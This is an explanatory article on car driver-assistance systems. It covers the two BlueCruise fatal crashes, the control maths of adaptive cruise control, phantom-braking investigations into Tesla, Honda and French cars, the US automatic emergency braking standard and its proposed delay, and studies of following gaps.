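Several of these limits were present in two fatal crashes in early 2024. Both involved a 2022 Ford Mustang Mach-E using BlueCruise, Ford's partial automation system, which lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on certain mapped motorways while a camera checks where they are looking. In each crash, the Ford hit a stationary car at night at more than 70 mph (113 km/h), and neither the driver nor the car braked or steered beforehand. Three people died, none of them in the Fords.

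In San Antonio, Texas, the Ford was doing 74.7 mph (33 m/s) when it hit a Honda that had stopped in the centre lane. The module that should have stored the sensor data recorded nothing, possibly because it lost power in the impact, so investigators do not know whether the sensors detected the Honda. Other modules showed that automatic emergency braking (AEB) was switched on but that the car never requested it. By design, Ford's ACC would not have responded to the stopped Honda at that speed.

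The San Antonio driver had a clear view of about 1,300 feet (396 metres), or 12 seconds. Braking at about 1.4 m/s² over that whole distance would have stopped the car. But the driver was mostly looking at the central screen, which was showing directions to a charging station. BlueCruise had twice warned the driver to watch the road, 29 seconds and 8 seconds before the crash. In the last five seconds, the driver looked ahead only in brief glances totalling at most a second. BlueCruise gave no further warning because its timer allowed five seconds of looking away, and a glance of 0.2 seconds reset it.

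The Philadelphia crash happened on a right-hand bend in a work zone, where the Ford was doing about 72 mph (32 m/s) in a 45 mph limit. It hit a Hyundai Elantra whose driver had stopped to help a broken-down Toyota Prius. This time the module did save the last two seconds of sensor data:

| Time before impact | Vehicle logged ahead | Confidence (0 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 s | Moving, 71 m ahead and 4.7 m to the right | 0 |
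| 1.8 s | Moving, 71 m ahead and 5.1 m to the right | 0 |
| 1.6 to 0.6 s | None | 0 |
| 0.4 s | Stationary, 15 m ahead | 0 |
| 0.2 s | Stationary, 8 m ahead | 0 |

The NTSB thinks the moving vehicle was a Hyundai Genesis that had just swerved around the stopped cars. Two seconds before impact, the Elantra was about 64 metres ahead, closer than the Genesis, but the log still listed the Genesis as the lead vehicle. The software also calculated a time to collision of about seven seconds with the Genesis, which was already in the next lane. The curve or the way the software does the calculation may explain that.

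The Elantra appeared in the log only 0.4 seconds before impact, probably detected by radar alone, since the camera had not detected a threat. Its confidence score was 0. The Ford requested a collision warning within the last 0.2 seconds, too late to help. Even full braking from the moment of detection would have slowed the Ford by only about 4 m/s. The log covers just two seconds and stores only the lead vehicle, so it cannot show whether the sensors had detected the Elantra earlier and lost it.

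NTSB estimated the Philadelphia driver's blood alcohol level at 0.14 to 0.19 g/dL, about twice the legal limit of 0.08. The driver was also probably using a phone held up near the top of the steering wheel, which the monitoring camera classed as looking at the road. The bend limited the view of the Elantra to about 160 metres, and the Genesis may have blocked part of it. Stopping within 160 metres takes hard braking of 3.2 m/s² from the driver's speed of 71 mph, but a fairly gentle 1.3 m/s² from 45 mph.

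NTSB named the drivers' failure to respond as the probable cause of both crashes, and linked it to overreliance on the automation. In San Antonio it also listed the system's inability to detect and respond to the stationary car as a contributing factor. In Philadelphia it listed the driver's speed, and Ford's failure to connect its speed-limit function properly with BlueCruise. This division of responsibility seems fair, but the design left an inattentive driver with almost no backup. BlueCruise could operate at speeds where its ACC would not slow for a stopped car, and Ford told investigators that it would not expect current AEB systems using radar and cameras to do so reliably in such conditions either.

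The board issued six recommendations. Two went to Ford:

- Improve driver monitoring so that it adds up repeated short glances away, recognises a phone in the driver's line of sight and warns sooner.
- Require AEB to be on during BlueCruise, and set tighter limits on how far the speed-limit function lets the car exceed the posted limit. The existing system allowed up to 20 mph over.

NTSB also asked NHTSA to require better driver monitoring, crash notification and data recording across the industry. It asked the US Department of Transportation for guidelines on partial automation, including maximum operating speeds that match the whole system's capabilities. NTSB did not specifically ask Ford, in any of the six recommendations, to make ACC respond to stationary vehicles at higher speeds. Lowering the maximum operating speed would also close the gap between the speeds at which drivers can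 use the system and the speeds at which it responds to stationary vehicles, without adding to the risk of false braking.

From September 2029, a new US standard will require AEB on most new cars to avoid hitting stationary vehicles at up to 62 mph, in daylight and darkness. Between 62 and 90 mph, the system only has to activate. NTSB calculated that emergency braking that just prevents a collision from 62 mph would slow a car travelling at 74 mph to about 39 mph at impact. That would make a crash much easier to survive but would not give drivers the early, gentle braking they expect from ACC. NHTSA's investigation continued after the two crashes, and in June 2025 the agency was still asking Ford for information (NHTSA, *Information Request ID EA25001-01*, 2025).

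### Why cut-ins cause hard braking

When another car moves into the gap, ACC may have detected it perfectly well and still respond in a way the driver dislikes. Suppose a car is doing 28 m/s with its time gap set to 1.5 seconds, and another car doing 25 m/s pulls in 15 metres ahead. The target distance is 42 metres, so the illustrative control law gives:

0.1 × (15 − 42) + 0.4 × (25 − 28) = −2.7 − 1.2 = −3.9 m/s²

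The required deceleration is only 0.3 m/s². More than two-thirds of the commanded braking comes from the gap error, which the other driver created suddenly. The cap reduces the command to 3.5 m/s².

After about one second the two speeds match, and the gap stops shrinking at roughly 13.6 metres. The immediate danger has passed, but the control law still commands 2.4 m/s² of braking because the gap is 24 metres short of its target. The car keeps slowing to about 22 m/s, 3 m/s slower than the car that cut in, and then speeds up. Ten seconds after the cut-in, it has restored most of the gap. These figures leave out the system's response delay, which would make a real car start braking later, so the driver might complain that the braking was both late and too hard.

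A human driver would probably widen the gap more slowly. Braking at 1 m/s² for four seconds would slow the car to 24 m/s and leave it 11 metres behind the other car. The gap would then grow by one metre every second, and after another 25 seconds it would reach 1.5 seconds. People in the car would feel one mild slowdown, and the traffic behind would hardly need to react.

That comfort comes with added risk, since the car would be less than one second behind the other vehicle for about 17 seconds. If the other driver braked at 6 m/s² when the gap was shortest, a follower who took one second to react and then braked equally hard would need about 20 metres to avoid a collision, but would have only 11. The driver accepts this risk partly because they can watch the other car and the road beyond it, and judge whether hard braking is likely. ACC has less information, which is a reasonable argument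 for restoring the gap faster than a person would, but doesn't justify 3.5 m/s² in every case.

### Softening the response

Designers can reduce the gap gain, k1. Halving it to 0.05 lowers the first command in the example from 3.9 to 2.55 m/s². They can also temporarily shorten the target gap, as ISO permits, to the present gap of about 0.54 seconds and then let it grow back to 1.5 seconds. The gap error then starts at zero, and the first command is 1.2 m/s². With either method, the car stays close to the other vehicle for longer.

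Lower gains also affect the traffic behind. *A unified dynamical modeling framework for cruise control and adaptive cruise control* (2026) gives a condition for string stability, which for the textbook law becomes:

k2 × h + ½ × k1 × h² ≥ 1

If the left side is below 1, some small speed disturbances grow as they pass from car to car. The illustrative gains give 0.71 at a time gap of 1.5 seconds, and the gains that earlier researchers measured in commercial systems also give values below 1. Halving k1 lowers the illustrative result to 0.66, and halving k2 lowers it to 0.41. To reach 1 without changing k1 or the time gap, k2 would have to rise to about 0.6, which would make the car respond 50% more strongly to every change in the lead vehicle's speed. A softer setting can therefore make one driver more comfortable while making drivers further back brake harder.

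Detecting the cut-in sooner does little on its own to ease this trade-off. One second earlier, at the same speeds, the other car would have been 18 metres ahead instead of 15, and the same law would still have produced braking of 3.6 m/s². To make use of the extra time, the controller has to start braking gently before the other car has finished moving over. If that car then stays in its own lane, the driver has been slowed unnecessarily.

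*Anti-bullying Adaptive Cruise Control* (2024) used simulation to test a predictive controller that estimates how aggressively another driver is behaving and adjusts its response. Of the three controllers compared, ordinary ACC had the least steady speed because it reacted only after the other car had cut in. The new controller was much smoother, but it braked harder than the other predictive controller to avoid conflicts with aggressive drivers. Prediction can therefore remove some unnecessary speed changes, but a very tight cut-in still requires firm braking.

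### AAA's test in Los Angeles traffic

Cut-ins were the most common problem in a road test by AAA, the American motoring organisation. For *ADA Traffic Jam Evaluation* (August 2025), AAA staff drove five cars with partial automation on Los Angeles motorways over five days in October 2024. Each car covered 342 miles on average, mostly in heavy traffic, at an average speed of 21 mph (34 km/h). The drivers pressed a button whenever the system behaved abnormally or unsafely, or when they felt they had to take over, and then described what had happened. Other staff checked the events against video and pedal data.

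They recorded 533 notable events, one every 3.2 miles or 9.1 minutes. The drivers intervened in 451 of them, or 85%.

| Problem | Events | Driver intervened | Miles between events, hands-on systems | Miles between events, hands-off systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inadequate response to a cut-in | 199 | 179 | 6.7 | 15.0 |
| Inadequate lane centring | 151 | 110 | 8.4 | 22.9 |
| No restart after a stop | 71 | 71 | 14.6 | 688.5 |
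| ACC or lane centring switched off | 57 | 55 | 21.7 | 68.8 |
| Inadequate deceleration | 43 | 30 | 27.6 | 114.7 |
| Other | 12 | 6 | 113.3 | 229.5 |
| All | 533 | 451 | 2.3 | 7.2 |

Inadequate responses to cut-ins were more than four times as common as inadequate deceleration behind other traffic. That is plausible in slow, dense traffic, where other cars merge constantly, gaps are short and there are few long approaches to a stopped queue. The test therefore provides little evidence about the high-speed problem in the BlueCruise crashes.

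The test drivers decided which responses were inadequate. AAA defined a poor response to a cut-in as one that was not "normal" or not safe, which could cover braking too late, too weakly or too hard. AAA also says that drivers had to brake to avoid a collision in these cases, once every 27 minutes on average. The data don't quite support that claim, because nobody knows what the car would have done if the driver had waited. The drivers swapped cars between sessions, which reduced the effect of any one person's tolerance, but all of them were looking for faults. The counts are better evidence of how often a watchful driver loses confidence in the system than of how often the car would have crashed.

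The choice of following gap probably affected the results too. AAA used the shortest setting in four of the cars because too many vehicles had cut in at longer gaps during trial drives. The Lexus could not use its shortest setting in hands-free mode, so it ran at the second shortest. A short gap discourages some drivers from merging but leaves less room when another driver does merge. AAA's fact sheet on the test, *2025 Active Driving Assistance Systems* (2025), advises drivers to choose a gap that gives them enough time to react.

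The two hands-off systems, in a Ford and the Lexus, had notable events about a third as often as the three hands-on systems, in a Honda, a Mazda and a Volkswagen. Hands-off driving does not itself make a car brake better, but the cars had different sensors and software, and the hands-off systems also used detailed maps of the roads on the route. The Mazda accounted for 218 of the 533 events. Without it, the hands-on cars had an event every 3.1 miles, a little over twice as often as the hands-off cars.

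The hands-off systems also prompted drivers to put their hands back on the wheel 126 times, once every 5.5 miles, and AAA left these prompts out of its event counts. The prompts often came on faster curves or where lane markings were worn, so some may have put the driver in control just before the system would have made a mistake.

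## Why does the car brake when nothing is in the way?

ACC uses filters to avoid braking for every bridge and road sign. These filters can make it miss a stopped vehicle, but they still let some harmless objects through, and the car brakes for them. Drivers usually call this phantom braking. Both ACC and AEB can do it, but the risks differ.

### False braking by ACC and by AEB

ACC can brake falsely only while it is on, and ISO limits its braking to 3.5 m/s² at motorway speed, whereas automatic emergency braking (AEB) can brake falsely at any time and close to the limit of the tyres. NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, treats the two as separate problems in its *ODI Resume* (2026), which closed an investigation of Tesla cars. NHTSA notes that Tesla's AEB gives a sound and a visual warning when it intervenes. If a Tesla brakes silently with ACC on, the cause is therefore probably ACC.

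The difference matters most to the driver behind. Suppose two cars are travelling at 30 m/s, 45 metres apart, and the second driver brakes exactly as the first car does, but 1.5 seconds later. The gap shrinks by the speed the first car loses multiplied by 1.5 seconds. If ACC wrongly slows the first car by 6.7 m/s (15 mph), the gap shrinks by 10 metres, to 35 metres. If AEB wrongly brings it to a stop, the gap shrinks by the full 45 metres. A driver following at 15 metres would have 5 metres left if ACC braked, but would hit the car if AEB did.

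Drivers cannot always tell which system braked. A car that adjusts its speed to road signs can slow sharply after misreading one, so some reports of phantom braking may involve neither a false obstacle nor automatic emergency braking (AEB).

### What the sensors mistake for an obstacle

Overpasses are mainly a problem for radar. At a distance of 150 metres, the underside of a bridge 5 metres high is less than 2 degrees above the straight-ahead line of a sensor mounted half a metre above the road. A radar that measures height poorly cannot distinguish the bridge from an object in the lane. Slopes can make this worse. If the car is climbing a 3% gradient that levels off just ahead, the sensor points directly at the bridge.

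A metal plate lying flat on the road can also trigger braking. Adler's *NHTSA probes Freightliner Cascadia automatic emergency braking* describes a test at the agency's test centre in which a Freightliner lorry braked hard when it detected a steel plate of the kind that covers holes in roadworks. The lorry's maker, Daimler Truck, objected that the test did not represent real driving. The objection seems weak, since road crews often use such plates, although a lorry may meet far fewer of them than bridges.

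In bends, ACC can brake unnecessarily for a vehicle in the next lane or an object beside the road. As a car enters a bend, a barrier or parked lorry on the outside of the curve is briefly straight ahead of it.

Cameras produce different errors from radar. A shadow gives no radar echo, but in a camera image its dark, sharp-edged shape can resemble the dark area under a vehicle. Brussels Signal's *Another state launches probe into driver-assisted systems after reports of ‘phantom breaking’* also lists road markings, overhead signs and dirty windscreens as causes. A new windscreen can also cause errors if the repairer does not recalibrate the camera behind it.

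Automatic emergency braking uses a camera, a radar or both, depending on the car, as Mihalascu explains in *How Does Automatic Emergency Braking Know When To Stop?*. If a car has both, its software has to handle conflicting readings. For example, a bridge may produce a strong radar echo while the camera shows an open road.

Suppose each of two sensors wrongly reports an obstacle for one harmless object in 1,000 and misses one real obstacle in 100, and that their mistakes are unrelated. If the car brakes only when both sensors report an obstacle, it brakes for one harmless object in a million but misses about 2% of real obstacles. If it brakes when either sensor reports one, it misses only one real obstacle in 10,000 but brakes for about two harmless objects in 1,000. Real sensors do worse because some conditions, such as heavy spray, affect both at once.

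### The threshold trade-off

Designers face a similar choice with a single sensor when they set the threshold, the confidence score an object must reach before the car brakes for it. With a lower threshold, the car misses fewer obstacles but does more false braking.

Even a tiny error rate can cause many false brakings, because cars pass so many harmless objects. The Tesla investigation covered 695,000 cars. If each drove 12,000 miles a year and judged ten objects per mile, together they would make 83.4 billion judgements a year. If one judgement in a million wrongly triggered the brakes, the fleet would brake falsely about 83,000 times a year, or about once every eight years per car.

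Real emergencies are rare by comparison. If each car met one real obstacle every 100,000 miles, the fleet would meet about 83,000 a year. Even if the system braked for every one of them, half of all its braking would be false alarms, despite an error rate of one in a million.

The table uses invented figures to show the effect of moving the threshold. In this example, the scores of harmless objects and real obstacles form two bell curves with centres six standard deviations apart, and the car judges each object only once.

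| False alarms per million harmless objects | False brakings a year in the fleet | Real obstacles missed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 8,300 | 21% |
| 1 | 83,000 | 11% |
| 10 | 834,000 | 4% |

In this example, reducing misses from 11% to 4% makes false braking ten times as common. Better sensors or software can move the two curves further apart. If they were seven standard deviations apart, the system would miss only about 1% of obstacles with the same 83,000 false brakings. An update that only raises the threshold will also reduce complaints about false braking, but the car will miss more real obstacles, and owners are unlikely to notice until it fails to brake for one.

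### The Tesla investigation

NHTSA opened its investigation of 2021 and 2022 Tesla Model 3 and Model Y cars on 16 February 2022, after complaints of sudden braking began to climb in November 2021. It had received 99 complaints by the end of 2021 and 314 by the time it opened the investigation. The investigation covered Tesla's ACC and the two partial automation packages built on it, Autopilot and Full Self-Driving, but not AEB.

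NHTSA had counted about 25,900 incidents, after removing duplicates, when it closed the case on 29 June 2026. Tesla had received 25,731 reports and the agency 1,182. Even if every incident involved a different car, 3.7% of the 695,000 cars would be affected. The number of affected cars is uncertain because NHTSA also gave a separate count of 3,547 unique vehicle identification numbers in its closing document and did not explain how it relates to the total.

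Drivers typically reported that their cars slowed by 10 to 20 mph within one to three seconds at highway speed, with no vehicle ahead in their lane. Many described sunny weather and shadows on the road. Drivers usually pressed the accelerator to override the braking, and the cars did not stop completely or leave their lanes. The agency identified no crashes.

A car that loses 10 mph (4.5 m/s) over three seconds decelerates at 1.5 m/s². One that loses 20 mph (8.9 m/s) in one second decelerates at 8.9 m/s², which is nearly full braking on a dry road and far above the ISO cap for ACC. Probably few cars, if any, braked that hard, because drivers were estimating and the largest loss may not have happened in the shortest time. The middle of both ranges, 15 mph in two seconds, gives 3.4 m/s², just under the cap. That is still more than twice the deceleration most people find comfortable, and these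 drivers had no warning and could see no reason for the braking.

Tesla had stopped using radar in these models in mid-2021 and switched to cameras alone. NHTSA found that some of the patterns in Tesla's complaint and field data matched this change. The timing is consistent with the change being the cause, and so are the shadows, which affect cameras but not radar. But the agency did not say that the change was the cause, and cars with radar also brake falsely.

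Tesla released software updates in February and March 2022 that targeted the unexpected braking. Reports fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and 3 in the first half of 2026. The updates probably helped, but it is unclear from these counts how much. Most of the complaints to the agency arrived after it had opened the case, and they rose around the time of a recall, the opening of the case and news coverage. If publicity prompted complaints, less publicity may explain some of the later decline. Owners may also have grown used to the braking or stopped using ACC.

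The agency closed the case because it saw a "low demonstrated hazard to drivers". Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026) also reported this reason. The cars had stayed in their lanes, and the gap to the vehicle behind had not shrunk enough to cause a collision. The agency ordered no recall, but it stated in the closing document that ending the investigation is not a finding that no safety defect exists, and it can act again if circumstances change.

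The absence of crashes in so many reports is good evidence that a single false braking of this kind rarely ends in one. It is weaker evidence that the cars were safe by themselves, because the outcome also depended on drivers pressing the accelerator quickly and traffic behind leaving enough room. Crash counts also don't measure how it felt to supervise a system meant to relieve drivers of work and be alarmed by it on an empty road, which was part of the owners' complaint.

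### False emergency braking in other makes

Honda has faced two US investigations over AEB. *Honda Preliminary Evaluation PE22003* began in February 2022 with the CR-V and the Accord, after drivers reported sudden braking with no apparent obstruction ahead. In April 2024 NHTSA added newer model years and upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, the last stage before it can seek a recall, to examine the allegations further. According to AP's *US probe of Hondas that can activate emergency braking for no reason*, the case then covered nearly 3 million vehicles and 1,294 complaints. The allegations included 47 crashes and 93 incidents with injuries (NHTSA, 2024).

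Honda's system has drawn complaints of false braking even though it combines radar and a camera (Sophia and Shah, 2024).

The second case, which NHTSA upgraded in January 2025, concerns 295,125 Honda Insight and Passport vehicles (*ODI Resume*, 2025). The agency had reviewed 475 reports, three of which alleged a crash. Honda suggested that some customers had not properly understood AEB and its limits, but many owners said that dealers could not reproduce the braking or told them it was normal. Both sides could be right about different incidents, since a car may correctly detect a hazard that its driver has not noticed. But if a fault occurs only once in thousands of miles, a dealer's failure to reproduce it is weak evidence that it doesn't exist.

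| Vehicles | System | Number of vehicles | Reports | Alleged crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla Model 3 and Model Y, 2021–2022 | ACC | 695,000 | about 25,900 | 0 |
| Honda Insight, 2019–2022, and Passport, 2019–2023 | AEB | 295,125 | 475 | 3 |
| Honda CR-V, 2017–2022, and Accord, 2018–2022 | AEB | nearly 3 million | 1,294 | 47 |

The Tesla case produced about 23 times as many reports per car as the Insight and Passport case, but only the Honda cases included alleged crashes. False braking by AEB is probably rarer but more dangerous each time, which fits the calculation for the driver behind. The comparison is rough because manufacturers collect complaints differently and publicity affects how many people report.

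In France, the complaints drew attention after a crash on the A40 motorway in April 2025. According to Brussels Signal, a 2020 Peugeot 208 travelling at about 120 km/h suddenly braked at full force with no visible obstacle, and another vehicle hit it from behind. The driver, named Peyrache in The Connexion's *‘120km/h to zero in seconds’*, recalled a clear, dry day with no cars ahead or alongside. The police asked for a technical examination, but the prosecutor's office declined because nobody had died. Without that examination, nobody can say whether automatic emergency braking, another system or a brake fault stopped the car.

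Peyrache then appealed for other accounts and received more than 600. These show that many drivers recognise the problem, but not how common it is, because the appeal was for bad experiences. In October 2025 the French transport ministry started a technical survey of manufacturers and opened a public questionnaire. The questionnaire, Ministère de la Transition écologique's *Signalements freinages intempestifs*, is open to owners of many makes. According to its text, the government's vehicle surveillance service is investigating cases of unexpected braking. Belgium's road safety institute has begun its own inquiry.

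French owners also complain that they cannot prove what happened. In a written question in the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, a deputy argues that manufacturers usually lock the car's data behind their own tools, so an owner needs the manufacturer's consent or a court case to show that the system malfunctioned. The argument is strong because the BlueCruise investigators depended heavily on recorded sensor data, and even they had little of it. In July 2026, Topalidou reported in *Drivers in France take legal action over ‘phantom braking’* that eleven drivers had filed a legal complaint.

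### The US rule on AEB

In 2024 the United States adopted Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127, its first performance standard for AEB in cars and light trucks. The current text, eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*, requires that the car not touch the vehicle ahead in track tests. When that vehicle is stationary, the test car must avoid it without any help from the driver at up to 80 km/h. Other tests, at 70 to 100 km/h, apply the driver's brake at moderate strength one second after the warning. All the tests with a vehicle ahead take place in daylight, and the tests in darkness use pedestrian dummies.

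Two further tests check for false activation, both at 80 km/h:

- The car drives towards a steel plate, 2.4 by 3.7 metres and 25 millimetres thick, fixed flat on the road.
- The car drives between two stationary cars that stand 4.5 metres apart.

Testers run each test with and without pressing the brake. The car fails if its automatic braking adds 0.25 g (2.5 m/s²) or more to the driver's own braking. A car can therefore pass even if, with nothing in its way, it brakes somewhat harder than the 0.21 g that McLaughlin's drivers found slightly uncomfortable behind a slower car.

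The tests cover a metal object on the road and vehicles beside the lane, but they omit several other known causes of false braking. The road is straight, the rules forbid testing under bridges or overhead signs, and no test reproduces a confusing shadow. The tests also include too few runs to measure a rare error. A hundred runs without false braking would show, with 95% confidence, only that the car brakes falsely in fewer than about 3% of such encounters. Showing that the rate is below one in a million would take about three million runs without false braking. The tests can catch a badly designed system, but measuring how often an ordinary one brakes falsely requires data from cars on the road.

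Carmakers asked NHTSA to let them fit an off switch for automatic emergency braking (AEB). The agency refused in *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024), with only narrow exceptions, such as for police vehicles and towing. The refusal protects drivers who would switch AEB off once and forget about it, but owners whose cars brake when nothing is in the way will not be able to simply switch it off.

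The carmakers objected mainly to the ban on any contact in the tests, and wanted the rule to allow impacts at up to 10 km/h. The ban affects false braking because AEB has to brake earlier to avoid all contact. To stop from 40 km/h at 9 m/s², a car has to start braking 0.6 seconds before it would hit the obstacle. From 80 km/h it needs 1.2 seconds. In the extra time, an attentive driver might still have steered away, or the object might have turned out to be harmless.

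The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the carmakers' trade group, argued in its petition to NHTSA that even the best car in the agency's tests had made contact in at least one run of the hardest test. NHTSA answered in November 2024 that the requirement was practicable. One car it had tested could already meet the requirements and cost less than the market average. The share of tested cars that avoided a stationary target in every run at 70 km/h had also risen from 10% to 56% in a single model year. The Alliance also sued to overturn the rule, which its head called "wrong on the science" (Carrier Management, 2025).

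### The proposed delay to 2031

The standard was due to apply from 1 September 2029. By September 2025 the agency was already planning to give carmakers two more years, according to Claims Journal (2025). The proposal it published on 24 November 2026 would move the date to 1 September 2031 for large manufacturers and 1 September 2032 for small ones. The change is still only a proposal, and the public will have 60 days to comment once it appears in the Federal Register, although the title of NHTSA's announcement, *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, makes it sound final.

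The agency's reason is that the technology "has not progressed as much as expected". Preliminary tests of 2025 models showed that AEB still had trouble avoiding contact consistently at high speed and in low light. This doesn't necessarily contradict the progress the agency reported in 2024, which came from tests at 70 km/h. The announcement gives no figures for how far the cars fell short.

Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety's *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026) calls the delay unnecessary and dangerous. The group, an alliance of consumer, medical and safety organisations and insurers, points out that the original deadline already gave carmakers more than five years and that 90% of new cars have some form of automatic emergency braking (AEB). It also finds it odd that the same department is speeding up the approval of driverless cars, which rely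 on automatic braking. NHTSA estimated that the rule would save at least 360 lives and prevent at least 24,000 injuries a year. How much of that benefit a delay would lose depends on how many carmakers meet the standard early.

The 90% figure is better evidence that the rule is needed than that carmakers can easily meet it. Most cars have AEB because of a 2016 voluntary agreement with weak requirements. According to IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026), a system qualifies if it cuts the car's speed by 10 mph in one of two tests, run at 12 and 25 mph, or by 5 mph in both. Many current systems do much better, but the agreement doesn't require them to avoid a stopped car at 50 mph.

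The argument for delay relies less on false braking than drivers might expect. NHTSA asks the public for data on false activations and the risks of unexpected braking, but the test results it cites are for cars that failed to stop. If carmakers respond by making AEB more sensitive without improving its ability to distinguish obstacles from harmless objects, false braking will become more common. Two more years would help only if carmakers used the time to improve that ability.

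## Why does the following gap feel wrong, and what does changing it do?

Individual drivers rarely experience false braking, but they experience the following gap whenever they are behind another vehicle. Some find that ACC leaves too much room and lets other cars cut in, while others find that it follows too closely. Drivers can usually change the gap, but this also changes how hard their own car brakes and how hard the cars behind it have to brake.

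### The gaps people keep and the gaps systems offer

Drivers keep a time gap of 1 to 2 seconds when driving manually, according to Korbmacher and colleagues. The ISO limits for ACC include that range and extend slightly beyond it.

| Time gap | Where it comes from | At 50 km/h | At 110 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 s | Shortest setting ISO permits | 11 m | 24 m |
| 1.0 s | Lower end of what people keep | 14 m | 31 m |
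| 1.5 s | ISO requires at least one setting from here to 2.2 s | 21 m | 46 m |
| 2.0 s | Upper end of what people keep | 28 m | 61 m |
| 2.2 s | Top of the same ISO range | 31 m | 67 m |

Real systems also add a standstill distance, which the table leaves out. It is 5 to 15 metres in the formulas that Gunter and colleagues fitted to seven cars. With this distance included, the shortest settings leave a gap of 29 to 40 metres at 110 km/h, or roughly 1 to 1.3 seconds, and 17 to 23 metres at 50 km/h, or 1.2 to 1.6 seconds. The 50 km/h figures are less certain because the researchers tested the cars at higher speeds. A driver who likes the shortest setting on the motorway may therefore find that it leaves too long a gap in town.

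### An experiment on comfortable distances

The most direct comparison of ACC and manual following is the US Federal Highway Administration's *Preferred Following Distance as a Function of Speed* (2022). Twenty-four drivers from the Washington area followed a lead car along the same route twice, at nine speeds from 25 to 65 mph (40 to 105 km/h). In one drive they used ACC at its closest setting and rated the gap about once a minute. In the other they controlled the gap themselves, and the experimenters either recorded it or asked them to close up briefly to the smallest distance that still felt safe.

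The ACC held a time gap of about 1.4 seconds at 40 mph and above. Below that speed it held a distance of about 24 metres, so the time gap grew as the car slowed, reaching 2.1 seconds at 25 mph. According to the report, this was probably because the manufacturer judged anything under 24 metres too close.

Of the 804 ratings, 73% were "comfortable", 17% were "too far" and 10% were "too close". Drivers were least comfortable with the gap at 45 mph, where 56% of ratings were "comfortable", about a third were "too far" and 15% were "too close", so no single gap would have satisfied everyone. The U.S. DOT's summary, *Field Study on Adaptive Cruise Control* (2023), describes nearly 80% of drivers as consistently comfortable, a slightly higher figure than the 73% of ratings that were "comfortable".

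When the drivers drove manually, their comfortable gap was only about 0.35 seconds longer than the smallest gap they considered safe. That is 5 metres at 50 km/h and 11 metres at 110 km/h. A car with four settings spread evenly between 0.8 and 2.2 seconds has steps of almost half a second, so one press changes the gap by more than that difference. This may be why some drivers find one setting too close and the next too far.

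The drivers' opinions didn't match their own driving, though. At 40 to 45 mph they kept slightly longer gaps by hand than the ACC did, yet a third of them said the ACC followed too far back at 45 mph. The Federal Highway Administration takes this as a reason to rely on measured behaviour when designing gaps. The mismatch may arise because a gap feels different when the driver can close it at will. Or the drivers who wanted the ACC to move closer may be the ones who followed closely by hand, which the averages wouldn't show.

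The experiment tested only one gap setting, so it cannot show which gap the drivers would have picked. The researchers also dropped a participant who strongly resisted using ACC, which makes the ratings look slightly better. In a 2010 Californian study that the report cites, drivers could choose their gap, and 80% of the time they chose 0.6 or 0.7 seconds. Those gaps are about 20 metres at 110 km/h and below the ISO minimum for ordinary ACC, but the cars in that study exchanged data by radio and could respond sooner.

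### Gaps under one second

Many drivers leave a gap of less than one second on motorways, which some countries treat as an offence. In *Do adaptive cruise control and lane keeping systems make the longitudinal vehicle control safer?*, Varotto, Mons and colleagues (2022) recorded ten Dutch drivers in BMWs and Teslas. Each drove for a month without ACC or lane centring and then for two months with both available, covering about 12,400 km on average. The researchers split steady motorway driving into ten-second intervals. In 34% of the 5,622 intervals with a lead vehicle present throughout, the time gap averaged less than one second.

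They then looked at the ten seconds after each of the 3,731 intervals in which the gap was longer than one second. The gap fell below one second in 20% of cases with both systems off (264 of 1,313), compared with 3% with both on (62 of 2,184).

Drivers may switch ACC on in calmer traffic, which could explain part of that difference. The researchers therefore fitted a statistical model that allowed for speed, acceleration, the existing gap and the closing speed. Where a driver following by hand had a 57% chance of dropping below a one-second gap, the model implies a chance of 8% with ACC in one brand and 36% in the other. The brands are anonymous, but the difference between them suggests that ACC keeps a safe distance much more reliably in some cars than in others.

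A change of lead vehicle reduced the benefit. The gap was below one second in 28% of cases within ten seconds of a change, compared with 9% otherwise.

The drivers were all men aged 39 to 55 with high mileages, and the analysis left out their own lane changes and moments when they adjusted the system. It also included only gaps longer than one second, so it cannot show how long drivers spent at shorter gaps with ACC on. Most of the earlier road studies reviewed by Varotto and colleagues found longer average gaps with ACC, though one from 2019 found a shorter median gap in routine driving.

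### People do not keep one time gap

Most ACC systems aim for the same gap in seconds at every speed, but human drivers don't. *Human adaptive variability stabilises collective traffic dynamics* (Zhou, Jin and colleagues, 2026) shows this using three sets of recordings of human drivers: a line of 25 cars on a straight road in Hefei, China; eleven drivers who each repeated the same test-track runs; and ordinary traffic on two Californian freeways. The paper compares these with recordings of 22 commercial ACC cars.

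For each speed, the researchers took a lower limit, which the following distance fell below only 5% of the time, and an upper limit, which it exceeded only 5% of the time. With ACC, both limits rose with speed in nearly straight lines, as expected from a constant time gap. With human drivers, the lower limit also rose in a nearly straight line, but the upper limit rose gently at low speed and then much more steeply above a point between 14 and 34 km/h, depending on the driver.

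The pattern comes from how the gaps vary around their typical value. The researchers describe a driver's time gap as T = G + E, where G follows a bell curve around a usual value and E occasionally makes the gap much longer. As speed rises past about 24 km/h, those long gaps grow faster than speed does. Drivers still sometimes follow closely, but at other times they leave far more room.

This is good evidence for slow traffic but weaker evidence for motorways, because the bend lies at the speed of a moving queue and the repeated runs give detailed distributions only up to 34 km/h. A 2017 Dutch study of eight drivers, which Varotto and colleagues cite, is more relevant at higher speeds. At steady speed, the drivers kept longer gaps with ACC than when driving manually, but the gaps were shorter with ACC while accelerating or slowing. If that holds generally, the same setting would feel too long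 on a calm motorway and too short when traffic starts to bunch up.

### Too short or too long

If the lead vehicle brakes to a stop and the car behind brakes equally hard after a delay, the room left is:

room left = own speed × (time gap − delay)

A driver who takes one second to react therefore needs a gap of more than one second. ACC usually responds sooner than an inattentive driver but brakes less hard. The table assumes both vehicles start at 110 km/h and the lead vehicle brakes at 6 m/s². In the ACC columns, the lead vehicle slows only to 74 km/h, and ACC brakes at the ISO cap of 3.5 m/s². In the driver columns, the lead vehicle stops, and the driver behind also brakes at 6 m/s².

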